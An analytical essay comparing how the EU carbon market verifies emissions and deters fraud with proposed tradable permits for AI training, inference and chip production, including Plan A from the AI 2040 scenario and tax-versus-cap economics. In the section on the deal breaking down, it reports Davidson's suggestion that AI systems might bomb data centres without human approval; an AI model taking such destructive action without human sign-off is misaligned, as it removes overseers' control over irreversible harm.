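If the owner of the gas plant reported 20 per cent less gas than the plant burned, the owner would save about €9 million, but the supplier's invoice would show the true amount. The supplier wants to be paid for every cubic metre, and the plant doesn't want to pay for gas it never received, so each has a reason to check the meter. The European Commission's regulation therefore lets plants rely on invoices only if the buyer and seller are independent of each other. It also accepts the legal error limits of meters that the state already inspects for trade and tax purposes. Where fuel is taxed, the customs or tax office has a record too.

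The plant's electricity output would also expose underreported gas use. At an efficiency of 55 per cent, 10,800 terajoules of gas produce 1,650 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which the grid operator meters and the plant sells. If the owner reported a fifth less gas for the same electricity, the implied efficiency would be 69 per cent, higher than the roughly 64 per cent that the best gas plants in the world reach.

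The plant would therefore have to falsify several records, some of which belong to companies that would lose money by cooperating. This protection comes from the fuel trade and cost the carbon regulator almost nothing to set up. When an AI developer rents chips from an independent cloud company, its bills provide a similar protection. A developer that trains on its own chips has no such bills, which makes the checks on data centres far more important.

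Invoices give weaker protection against false reporting for fuels other than pipeline gas. Pipeline gas has a fairly constant composition, but the carbon content of coal varies between mines and even between deliveries. An invoice shows how many tonnes of coal arrived but often little about the carbon in them, so the plant has to take samples and have them analysed. The EU requires an accredited laboratory and a sampling plan that the regulator has approved, but a false result would not conflict with any bill.

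Biomass such as wood chips counts as zero emissions if it meets sustainability criteria. In 2024 this exempt biomass emitted roughly 227 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 22 per cent of installations' counted emissions. Stack monitoring alone cannot show whether the wood was sustainable, so the exemption depends on certificates. An operator with a false certificate avoids surrendering an allowance for each tonne emitted.

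The verifier also has a conflict of interest, since the plant chooses and pays it. The EU tries to limit this conflict through accreditation. In 2024, national bodies had accredited 94 verifiers for installations; they suspended one and narrowed the scope of two others' accreditation. So few sanctions could mean that the verifiers are careful or that the supervisors are lenient.

Regulators also check the reports, but the share they analyse in detail varies widely between countries. Finland, the Netherlands and Poland said they had analysed every report from installations in detail for 2024, while Belgium analysed 10 per cent and Sweden 5 per cent. Across the whole system, regulators rejected 14 reports for breaking the rules after verifiers had passed them. Ten of these were in France.

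### What a shortfall costs

If the gas plant is 10,000 allowances short, its owner pays a penalty of €100 for each missing allowance, plus an adjustment for inflation since 2013, for a total of at least €1 million. The owner must still surrender the missing allowances, which cost another €750,000 at €75 each. The system's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), also requires governments to publish the names of operators that fall short. In eight countries, operators of installations can go to prison for breaking the rules.

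Firms that pay the fine still owe the missing allowances, and this protects the cap. If a firm could pay €100 instead of surrendering an allowance, no firm would pay more than €100 for one. The penalty would become a price ceiling, and once the market reached it, firms could emit as much as they liked by paying the penalty. When the price did pass €100 in 2023, firms still had to find an allowance for every tonne. Anyone designing a compute permit would also have to decide whether paying a fine removes the obligation to hold a permit. If it does, the cap becomes a tax when permit prices are high.

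The courts have applied the penalty strictly. In October 2013 the EU Court of Justice upheld it against two Swedish companies that held enough allowances at the deadline but had not handed them over. National courts could not reduce the amount, even though the companies had gained nothing from the mistake.

A second ruling, in April 2015, concerned a German sugar producer that had surrendered exactly the number of allowances in its verified report. The regulator later found that the report had left out some emissions. The court held that the automatic fine did not apply, because the company had covered the total that the verifier approved. The automatic fine therefore depends on the verified figure, even if that figure is wrong, though national law can still punish the reporting mistake.

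Compliance measured against those figures is very high. For 2024, operators responsible for more than 99 per cent of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time. Regulators imposed the penalty on 31 installations, about one in 280, and on 11 aircraft operators. Shipping companies surrendered over 99 per cent of the allowances due in their first year (MLex, *EU carbon market drives sharp fall in power-sector emissions, report says*, 2025), although they had to cover only 40 per cent of their 2024 emissions.

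These compliance rates compare the allowances firms surrendered with the emissions they reported. A firm that under-reported its emissions and surrendered enough allowances to cover the false total would count as fully compliant. Confidence in the reported totals has to come from the invoices, meters and chemistry used to calculate them.

### Tax fraud and theft

The largest of the best-known crimes in the EU's carbon market, none of which involved measuring emissions, was a value added tax (VAT) fraud that peaked in 2009. Sellers charged no VAT on allowances sold to a company in another EU country. When that company resold the allowances at home, it was supposed to charge VAT and pay it to the government. The fraudsters charged the tax, kept it and disappeared.

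With allowances at €14 and VAT at 20 per cent, a sale of a million allowances yielded €2.8 million in VAT. The next buyer could then sell the same allowances abroad to restart the cycle. Criminals had done this for years with mobile phones and computer chips, but allowances need no shipping and change hands in seconds, so criminals could repeat the cycle far more often.

In December 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion to VAT fraud over 18 months, and that up to 90 per cent of the trading volume in some countries was fraudulent. The French audit court later put France's share of the loss at €1.6 billion. France ended the fraud on its own market in June 2009 by exempting allowances from VAT, and Britain set the rate to zero at the end of July. Other countries made the buyer responsible for the tax, so sellers no longer collected VAT that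 they could keep.

In January 2010 thieves sent emails that appeared to come from the German authorities, tricked companies into revealing their passwords, and stole about 250,000 allowances worth more than €3 million. In November 2010 thieves took 1.6 million allowances, worth over €20 million, from the Romanian branch of the cement maker Holcim, which recovered some of them.

In January 2011, hackers broke into allowance accounts in several countries, including Austria, Greece and the Czech Republic. In Prague, a bomb threat emptied the registry's office shortly before a company found that about 475,000 of its allowances were missing. On 19 January, the Commission halted transfers between accounts across the EU. By then, roughly 2 million allowances worth nearly €30 million were missing. National registries reopened one at a time from early February, once they could show adequate security.

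Until 2012 each country ran its own registry, so a thief needed to find only the weakest one. That year the EU moved all the accounts into the single Union Registry, which required a second person to approve transfers and delayed most of them by about a day, giving victims time to notice a theft. Since 2018 EU law has also treated allowances as financial instruments, so the rules against insider dealing and market manipulation apply to them. The market is now large enough to need such rules. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), by the EU's financial markets supervisor, ESMA, put the market's size at €777 billion in 2025 and attributed about 62 per cent of the trading to investment firms and banks.

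These crimes cost taxpayers and account holders money but did not weaken the cap. A stolen allowance still covers only one tonne, and the tax fraud created no extra allowances. Governments could fix the faults by changing tax law and improving computer security, without altering the rest of the system. False emissions data would do more lasting damage, because it would let emissions exceed the cap and no change to the trading rules would reveal it.

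### China's falsified coal tests

China's national carbon market had this second kind of problem almost from the start. It began trading in July 2021 and covered about 2,200 companies in the power sector, which together emitted some 4.5 billion tonnes a year, several times the EU total. Most of these companies burned coal and, like European plants, calculated their emissions from fuel.

The weak point was the coal's carbon content. A company could use the result if it had its coal tested, but without a valid test it had to use a default of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, which the government had set high to encourage testing. The true value for ordinary coal is often near 0.026.

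A plant that burned a million tonnes of coal a year, with 20 gigajoules in each tonne, would have reported about 550,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide if it used the default instead of a test result of 0.026. At the 2021 price of around 50 yuan per allowance, the test result was worth nearly 28 million yuan (close to €4 million), while the maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan.

In July 2021, shortly before trading opened, China's environment ministry announced that a company in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, had altered its coal test reports. In March 2022 it publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of forging test reports, making up coal samples and reaching false conclusions. Plants hired firms like these to make their data reliable. Some of the forged numbers may have been close to the truth, since a plant that had never tested its coal also had a reason to invent a test.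 But the regulator could no longer tell which reports were genuine.

The EU also makes missing data expensive, as with its stack monitors, but it uses accredited laboratories as well, and a gas plant's main figure comes from a supplier's bill. In China, the figure that most affected a plant's costs came from a laboratory the plant had hired, and no counterparty would have noticed if it had been changed.

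The ministry reduced the incentive in March 2022 by lowering the default to 0.03085. It also began requiring plants to submit their data every month, which leaves less time to fabricate a year's worth of tests. Since May 2024, national regulations have set the penalty for falsified data at five to ten times the illegal gain, or at 500,000 to 2 million yuan where there is little or no gain. If the plant above saved 28 million yuan with a forged test today, it would face a fine of at least about 140 million yuan.

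## The case for tradable compute permits

An allowance in the EU system covers a tonne of carbon dioxide, which itself causes the damage. A permit for AI needs a different unit. Proposals from 2026 have chosen the compute used for the largest training runs, the electricity used to answer users, or the chips themselves. The choice of unit determines which companies need permits, who can check them, and how a company can reduce the number it needs.

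### A cap on the largest training runs

Christoph proposes requiring permits only for high-stakes training runs, which would leave most AI development alone. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, using a compute threshold and other signs of what the finished model might be able to do. It would then cap the total compute those runs could use in a given period and auction permits up to that total. Developers could trade the permits, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same amount of compute.

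Hundreds of companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, but these are weak because a developer that delays a model for three months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while a competitor that skips the tests gains a lead. A developer could recover part of that cost if better safeguards reduced the number of permits it had to buy. Trading would also let the developers that value large training runs most outbid the others, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide which projects deserve the compute.

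A compute threshold alone doesn't limit total compute use or put a price on it. The 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government if a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but it didn't limit how many models of that size they could train. Under a cap with tradable permits, each training run leaves less compute for everyone else, and the price of a permit rises with demand.

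Christoph doesn't propose a figure for the cap. A cap of 10^28 FLOP a year, for example, would allow 20 runs the size of Grok 4's, or one run 20 times as large if a single developer bought all the permits. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable model anyone trains, the regulator would also need to limit the size of each run.

Random audits of runs and escalating penalties would enforce the cap. Christoph aims to make cheating more expensive than complying, not to watch every run as it happens. The necessary penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a hidden run would have needed permits worth $50 million. If auditors have a one in four chance of finding it, the penalty must exceed $200 million; at one in ten, it must exceed $500 million. The EU can manage with a penalty not far above the price of an allowance because it compares every plant's allowances with its verified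 emissions every year.

Penalties that rise with each offence work best on companies that break the rules often and by small amounts. A developer that expected one very large hidden training run to put it months ahead might accept any fine it could afford. The EU also makes offenders surrender the missing allowances later, which makes up for the excess emissions. An AI developer could also surrender missing permits later, but it would already have trained the model.

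Christoph acknowledges that someone has to define a high-stakes run, that developers could split a large run into pieces that fall below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring system to surveil private research. Bank regulators face similar trade-offs when they require more capital against riskier assets, and Christoph concludes from banking and carbon markets that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That holds only if the cap is low enough to make permits scarce. In the EU's trial period, the cap was a few per cent too high, and allowances were worth only a few cents by the end.

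Most countries depend on a few others for chips and cloud computing and have little influence over how AI develops. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, testing facilities and safety research in countries that lack them, and would let coalitions of countries recognise one another's audits. This might win support from governments in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. But the governments that host the big developers would have to send this money abroad, and the EU's example is not encouraging, since most of its auction revenue goes to its own members' governments.

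### Allowances for answering users

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit only inference. They worry less about dangerous models than about energy use and the market power of leading developers, who use chips that universities and small companies can't afford. OpenAI answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which they estimate takes around 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly as much as training a leading model.

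They leave training out because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and would harm research. Inference may also suit a market better than training. A developer carries out only a few very large training runs, and half a run is of little use. Inference runs all day, brings in much of the revenue, and can be reduced a little when permits become expensive, for example by sending easy questions to a smaller model.

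All companies above a certain number of FLOP would have to take part. Each year a regulator would give them allowances for the power they use for inference, such as ten allowances of one megawatt each. Companies could sell or bank spare allowances, and would pay a harsh penalty for using more power than their allowances covered. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi expect that AI companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". EU industry gets many of its allowances free for the same reason.

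They adapt the EU's formula for free allocation:

allowances = FLOP used × benchmark × assistance factor

The FLOP figure is the company's own, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean electricity or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. A company whose chips need less power than the benchmark has allowances left over and can sell them to less efficient competitors. Bornstein and Bedi hope this income would keep small, efficient companies in business while they try to break into the market.

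A regulator would need better data than is now public, because public figures can lead to estimates of OpenAI's power use for inference that differ by a factor of ten. Bornstein and Bedi put the electricity for OpenAI's answers at about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 35 megawatts, or 35 of their allowances. But OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its compute that year went to inference. Even if newer chips needed only 400 watts to match an H100, half of that fleet would draw 340 megawatts. The lower estimate is based on the electricity used for a typical text query, so it probably leaves out much of what the chips do.

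### What the theorem proves

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their scheme uses fewer FLOP than it otherwise would. Let x be the number of FLOP a company uses in a year. More FLOP give better answers, but with diminishing returns, so they write the remaining error as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP also costs an amount a in electricity, cooling and equipment. The company chooses x to get the highest possible score:

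u = −1/x^k − ax

It should keep adding FLOP until the last one reduces the error by exactly as much as it costs. One more FLOP reduces the error by k/x^(k+1). Setting this equal to a and solving for x gives the best choice:

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose that the company receives allowances for F FLOP and can buy or sell more at a price of b each. Since a spare allowance is worth b, the company sells all those it doesn't use, which is F − x. If that number is negative, it buys. Its score becomes:

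u = −1/x^k − ax + b(F − x) = −1/x^k − (a + b)x + bF

The last term, bF, is the same whatever the company does. The only change that affects its decision is that a FLOP now costs a + b instead of a:

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute without the scheme. If b is also 0.01, it uses 7.07 units, 29 per cent less. F doesn't appear in the answer, so a company with many free allowances cuts its use as much as one with none. The two firms in the earlier pollution example behaved the same way.

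The algebra is correct, but it assumes a price that the market has to produce. Bornstein and Bedi describe b as a "set price", and nothing in the theorem explains where it comes from. Suppose ten identical companies each have allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 units and sell 2.93. Nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and every company goes back to using 10 units.

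For the price to stay above zero, the regulator has to issue fewer allowances than companies want. For identical companies, the price at which the market clears is b = k/F^(k+1) − a, or zero if that is negative. With the same k and a as before:

| Allowances per company | Price | Use per company | Cut in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 10 | none |
| 9 | 0.0023 | 9 | 10% |
| 7.07 | 0.01 | 7.07 | 29% |
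| 5 | 0.03 | 5 | 50% |

The cut therefore depends entirely on how many allowances the regulator issues. The theorem shows that companies use less of something when it costs more. A tax of b on every FLOP would produce the same cut and differ only in who pays, because the company would lose the value of its free allowances, bF.

The same gap affects a second result. Bornstein and Bedi find that a company with enough allowances can end up better off under the scheme. With F = 10 and the numbers above, its score rises from −0.2 to −0.183 because it earns 0.029 by selling allowances. But another company pays that 0.029, so the payments cancel out across all companies. Each company was already using the amount that suited it best before the scheme began, so in this model any cap that binds must leave companies as a group worse off. This loss is not an argument against a cap, because the gain is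 supposed to go to people who breathe cleaner air or live in a less concentrated economy, and the model leaves them out.

### Why the total could still grow

The allocation formula has a more serious problem. The EU's version measures output in tonnes of steel or cement, while the system tries to reduce the carbon dioxide from making them. Bornstein and Bedi replace output with FLOP, even though they want companies to use fewer FLOP. A company that tripled its FLOP would receive three times as many allowances after a year or two.

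This undoes much of the incentive in the theorem, which treats F as fixed. Suppose each FLOP a company uses now earns it allowances for r FLOP later. For a company as efficient as the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, r is 1. If the price stays the same and the company doesn't mind waiting, its net cost per FLOP is a + b(1 − r). When r is 1, the price of allowances no longer affects how much compute the company uses, and it goes back to using 10 units. If its chips need 20 per cent less power than the benchmark, r is 1.25 and the company uses 11.5 units, more than it would with no scheme. The wait for the new allowances would weaken this effect but not remove it.

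The total has no ceiling either. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOP to fall with it. But if use triples while the benchmark falls by 20 per cent, the number of allowances rises to 2.4 times what it was. A lower benchmark also means the average company has more efficient chips, so each allowance covers more FLOP than before. A better name for such a scheme is a credit programme, the term they use in their own survey of trading systems for schemes in which companies earn credits for beating a baseline and total emissions can grow with the industry.

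The EU avoids this problem by limiting the total number of free allowances and scaling down plants' claims to fit. Bornstein and Bedi could add the same rule, so that a company's FLOP count affected its share of the allowances but not the total. The regulator would then have to choose that total for a fast-growing industry, a decision the formula had seemed to make unnecessary.

Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark also favours efficient chips over efficient models. Their main example of what they want to encourage is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had little access to the best chips and matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. It did this partly by activating only some of the network for each piece of text, which takes fewer FLOP. Under the formula, a company that halved its FLOP per answer would have spare allowances for a year or two, and would then receive half as many. A company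 that bought more efficient chips would keep its surplus until the benchmark caught up. To reward both equally, the regulator would have to count answers instead of FLOP, but answers can range from a single word to a whole computer program.

The scheme would reduce emissions most where no carbon cap exists. In the EU, lower electricity use by data centres would mainly free up allowances for other firms, except any that the market stability reserve later cancelled.

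### Permits to build chips and robots

The most ambitious proposal applies its permits to the production of hardware, because a company without chips can't train or run a model. It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 by six forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. They recommend its policies, which they call Plan A, but don't predict that governments will adopt them. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way. They delay it until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders.

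Plan A limits hardware partly to keep the United States and China in balance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. China might act to prevent this. The countries in the deal therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can monitor, and limit how fast it grows.

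*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which the countries let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 3,000 times the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Demand exceeds the cap, so permits become the main cost of expanding, at around $200,000 per robot.

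Some accounts of the plan give a slower rate. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a limit of one doubling a year. They may mean the later 2030s, since a supplement to the scenario has the stock of compute growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040.

Plan A's cap rises fourfold a year, unlike the EU's, which falls by a fixed amount each year. Permits can still be scarce under a rising cap if demand rises faster. But the EU's cap is meant to end most emissions, while Plan A's only slows an expansion that the AI Futures Project wants to happen.

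Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as giving the majority of the fees "to all American adults". The payment begins at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. The 2032 figure fits the robot price reasonably well. Eighty million permits at $200,000 would raise $16 trillion if companies had to buy all of them that year, and paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. Alexander's figures are $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a large fall in the prices of most goods. He says the dividend rises with compute production.

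Revenue has a much larger role here than in the EU because it addresses a problem that carbon markets don't have. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Economists have begun to study permits as a way to share income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential work, production will depend on the amount of physical capital, including chips and robots. The owners of that capital would then receive nearly all income. This supports collecting money where hardware is scarce. However, they think the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone a share of capital and paying a basic income out of taxes on capital.

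The LessWrong review predicts that the limit on robots would lead to long disputes over what counts as a robot, and it proposes leaving robots out of the main agreement at first. It also calls the $200,000 price too low, given how much a robot could produce under the plan's own assumptions.

Enforcement starts at the factories, because so few companies make advanced chips that inspectors can follow each one from the production line to a licensed data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could also find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The cap excludes ordinary computers and games consoles, since their chips are numerous and mostly harmless, but this exemption would become risky if someone could gather enough of those chips to train a dangerous model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan suggests that if production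 of consumer chips seems likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could either extend cap-and-trade to those chips or exempt only the ones that manufacturers had redesigned so that they couldn't train AI.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A's strength is that it gives researchers time and a lot of compute to make AI safe. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft, compares the plan to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood, and argues that the compute would make things much worse if the deal collapsed.

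The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do research faster still. Plan A halts progress in software from about 2030, just before this could happen, but lets hardware grow. Davidson calculates that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The effect of a breakdown would therefore depend heavily on its date:

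| Deal breaks down in | Increase in compute | Speed of the explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | normal | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times faster | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times faster | less than a day |

If the 5 billion H100s allowed under the 2032 cap could work together at a third of their full speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US order, in about a minute.

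Banned software improvements would also accumulate, because companies would have to publish new algorithms and the member countries would then ban the dangerous ones. A government that left the deal could put years of these improvements to use almost at once. Davidson thinks this would also make the deal less likely to last. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each country would be tempted to start one before somebody else did.

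The AI Futures Project's answer is a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them an encrypted message to continue. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres before the violator could use them.

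Davidson doubts that countries could enforce a deal by threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres. A delay of even a few days in detecting a breach or destroying the data centres could be fatal, and the cheater might have tampered with the monitoring equipment or sent troops to guard its data centres. He worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, since the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then these would make up most of the economy.

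Carrying out its threat would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 per cent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to the compute it had before the deal. China has 8 per cent of these stored chips and the United States has 80 per cent. China would therefore go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Davidson suggests that governments might have to let AI systems bomb data centres without waiting for human approval.

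The LessWrong review disputes the premise that speed is the main danger. It argues that the outcome depends more on how well people understand AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) when the intelligence explosion begins. Every year of the deal adds to that understanding, which counters the effect of the extra compute. The explosion also doesn't have to run as fast as the hardware permits.

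Another reason the plan's supporters would let compute grow during the pause is that they don't expect the deal to last for decades, so they want as much safety research as possible while it holds. Alexander points out that the main nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. But these examples also support Davidson's case. If such deals tend to collapse, the plan has a serious weakness, because a collapse becomes more dangerous with each year the deal lasts.

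The objection's weight depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99 per cent loses little if the explosion is faster. But someone who puts it at 10 per cent, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent any explosion, should worry that Plan A would create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

He would instead start by having governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. He concedes that better software may lead to smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read, while more compute lets developers use large models that reason in text people can check. He also concedes that algorithms leak more easily than chips. But governments could add chips later if software turned out to be the riskier path, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had.

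In cap-and-trade terms, Davidson's complaint is about how fast the cap grows. Governments could issue permits only for chips that replace worn-out ones, and companies could still trade those permits. Permits would then cost far more, so there would be strong pressure to raise the cap.

### Limiting use or limiting hardware

| | Training runs | Inference | Chips and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit covers | Compute for a high-stakes run | Power for answering users | Production of one unit |
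| Total | Capped for each period | Follows companies' own use | Grows up to fourfold a year |
| Allocation | Auction | Free, by benchmark | Auction |
| Enforcement | Random audits, escalating penalties | Penalties for exceeding allowances | Inspections and the threat of destruction |

A regulator can count carbon dioxide from coal at the mine or at the power station and get nearly the same total, because nearly all the carbon in coal ends up in the air. Counting chips does not show how much computation they will do or what it will be for, so a permit to build one would cover several years of unspecified use. An H100 running at a third of its full speed performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year, but it could spend that year training a model, answering users, forecasting the weather or standing idle.

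A hardware limit is crude because a hospital that needs chips to read scans pays the same for each permit as a company that wants to build the most powerful model in the world. The millions of AI chips that companies already own are also a problem. If these chips are exempt, the cap raises their value and gives their owners a windfall, and the largest owners are the companies that the regulator is most concerned about. If they need permits, the regulator first has to find them all.

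Permits for chip use are better targeted. Christoph's scheme would charge for the training runs that cause concern but not for the hospital's computing. However, the regulator would have to know what companies are doing with their chips year after year, and companies would have an incentive to describe a costly use as a cheaper one. A developer might claim that its chips were answering users if the cap were on training, or that they were training models if the cap were on inference.

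Davidson's objection also applies to limits on use, perhaps with more force. Under either of the two schemes that limit use, companies could keep building as many chips as they could afford, so the stock of hardware held back by the rules could keep growing. A developer with a million chips for inference could switch them to training as soon as it decided to break the rules or the government suspended the rules.

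Plan A limits both compute and capability. Permits restrict the number of chips, and inspectors in the licensed data centres check that nobody uses them to train models above an agreed level of capability. Each limit makes up for a weakness in the other, since the permits don't have to distinguish between uses and the inspectors have a known number of chips to watch. But the plan requires a treaty between rivals, foreign inspectors in every large data centre and an agreed share for each country. A single government could start Christoph's scheme on its own, though doing so might drive some training abroad.

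Mistakes would also be harder to correct with chip permits. When the EU found it had issued too many carbon allowances, it held back later auctions until the surplus began to shrink. A government that issued too many chip permits could stop selling new ones, but the chips companies had already built would keep working for years.

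## The case for a compute tax, or for rules without trading

A government can raise the cost of compute by taxing it, without having to allocate permits or supervise a market. If it is worried about what particular models can do, it can set conditions for training them and refuse to sell exemptions. Tradable compute permits are still only proposals, while the EU, California and New York have already passed laws that impose duties on developers of models trained with large amounts of compute.

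### When a fixed price beats a fixed quantity

If a regulator knew exactly what cutting back would cost companies, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. In the earlier example with firms A and B, a tax of 45 on each unit of pollution would lead A to cut 45 units and B to cut 15, just as the cap of 140 did. Growiec and colleagues treat Plan A's permits as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots whose proceeds go to citizens as a basic income. The one practical advantage they see in permits is that evasion is harder, because companies pay before they build.

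A regulator that is unsure about costs can fix the price with a tax or the total with a cap, but it can't be sure of the other. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which policy does more damage when the regulator misjudges those costs.

Suppose that each further unit cut costs c more than the one before, and brings b less benefit than the one before. The regulator aims for the cut at which it expects marginal cost and marginal benefit to be equal. Marginal cost then turns out higher or lower than expected by a random amount, which averages zero and has variance σ². The expected gain from using a tax instead of a cap is:

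advantage of a tax = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

The formula follows from how firms respond when marginal cost turns out θ higher than expected. Under a tax, they cut θ/c fewer units, which brings their marginal cost back down to the tax. This is too large a change, because the best response would be to cut θ/(b + c) fewer. Under a cap, firms can't cut any fewer. In each case, the loss is half of (b + c) times the square of the gap between the actual and the best response.

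Let c be 2, and let costs be equally likely to turn out 2 higher or 2 lower, so that σ² is 4. When they are 2 higher, the results are:

| | b = 1 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response: units fewer to cut | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Response under a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Response under a tax | 1 | 1 |
| Loss under a cap | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Loss under a tax | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| Advantage of a tax | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The losses are the same when costs are 2 lower. A tax leads to smaller losses when b is 1, because each extra unit of pollution does about as much harm as the one before, so it matters little if the total changes. When b is 5, harm rises quickly once the total is too high, so a cap works better.

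Carbon dioxide resembles the low-b case, because one year's emissions add little to what has built up since the nineteenth century, so each tonne emitted in a given year does about the same harm. Many economists have concluded from this that a carbon tax would be better than a cap. The EU has a cap partly because its tax laws need the consent of every member state. The Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992 but never got that consent, whereas emissions trading needed only a qualified majority.

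In the United States, the same kind of political calculation may favour a tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, while a minority in the Senate can block most other bills.

### How steep the danger is

For AI, the "cut" is the compute that developers give up. Its cost is the value of the models they would have trained, and its benefit is the harm avoided. Nobody has measured the slope of either the marginal cost or the marginal benefit curve, so the choice between a tax and a cap depends on what one believes about the danger.

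A cap makes sense if danger begins at a certain level of capability. If models below that level can't help an amateur make a biological weapon and models above it can, the compute that takes a model past the level adds far more danger than the compute before it. There is some evidence that abilities arrive in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which were nearly useless at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that many such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

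A sudden step in danger supports a cap only if the regulator knows roughly where the step is. If the step is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range of compute, each extra unit within that range adds the same expected danger. Then b is close to zero, and Weitzman's formula favours a tax, however sharp the step is.

People who prefer a tax often argue that frontier training compute grows so fast that a cap could easily turn out far too loose or far too tight, whereas with a tax companies at least know what they will pay. But in Weitzman's formula, the slopes determine whether a tax or a cap is better, and greater uncertainty only makes the difference larger, so unpredictable demand is a good argument for a tax only where b is smaller than c. If σ² doubles from 4 to 8, the tax's advantage of 0.5 becomes 1, and its disadvantage of 1.5 becomes 3.

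The formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. For AI, the two are probably correlated. When researchers find a method that makes large training runs much more valuable, demand jumps because the resulting models can do more, and such models may also be more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, companies would train more just when training may have become more dangerous.

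This problem, which Robert Stavins analysed for pollution in 1996, can reverse the result. In the example with b at 1, suppose that whenever cutting a unit costs 2 more than expected, it also prevents 1 more unit of harm than expected, and that whenever it costs 2 less, it prevents 1 unit less. The tax then has a disadvantage of 0.5 instead of an advantage of 0.5. This seems to me the best economic argument for capping frontier training, since it doesn't depend on knowing where the danger begins. For harms that grow steadily with use, such as the strain on power grids, a tax looks better.

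### Floors and ceilings

A regulator can also combine the two by auctioning permits under a cap, refusing bids below a floor price, and selling extra permits to anyone who will pay a ceiling price. California's carbon market has had both limits since 2021. The EU's market stability reserve responds to the number of allowances, not their price.

Suppose a regulator offers 20 permits a year, each for a training run the size of Grok 4's, with a price floor of $50 million and a price ceiling of $500 million. In a weak year only 12 bids reach the floor, so the regulator sells 12 permits and keeps the other eight. Without a floor, the price would have dropped to almost nothing, as it did in the EU's trial period. In a boom year developers want 35 permits even at $500 million each, and the regulator sells all 35, so the system works as a tax of $500 million per run.

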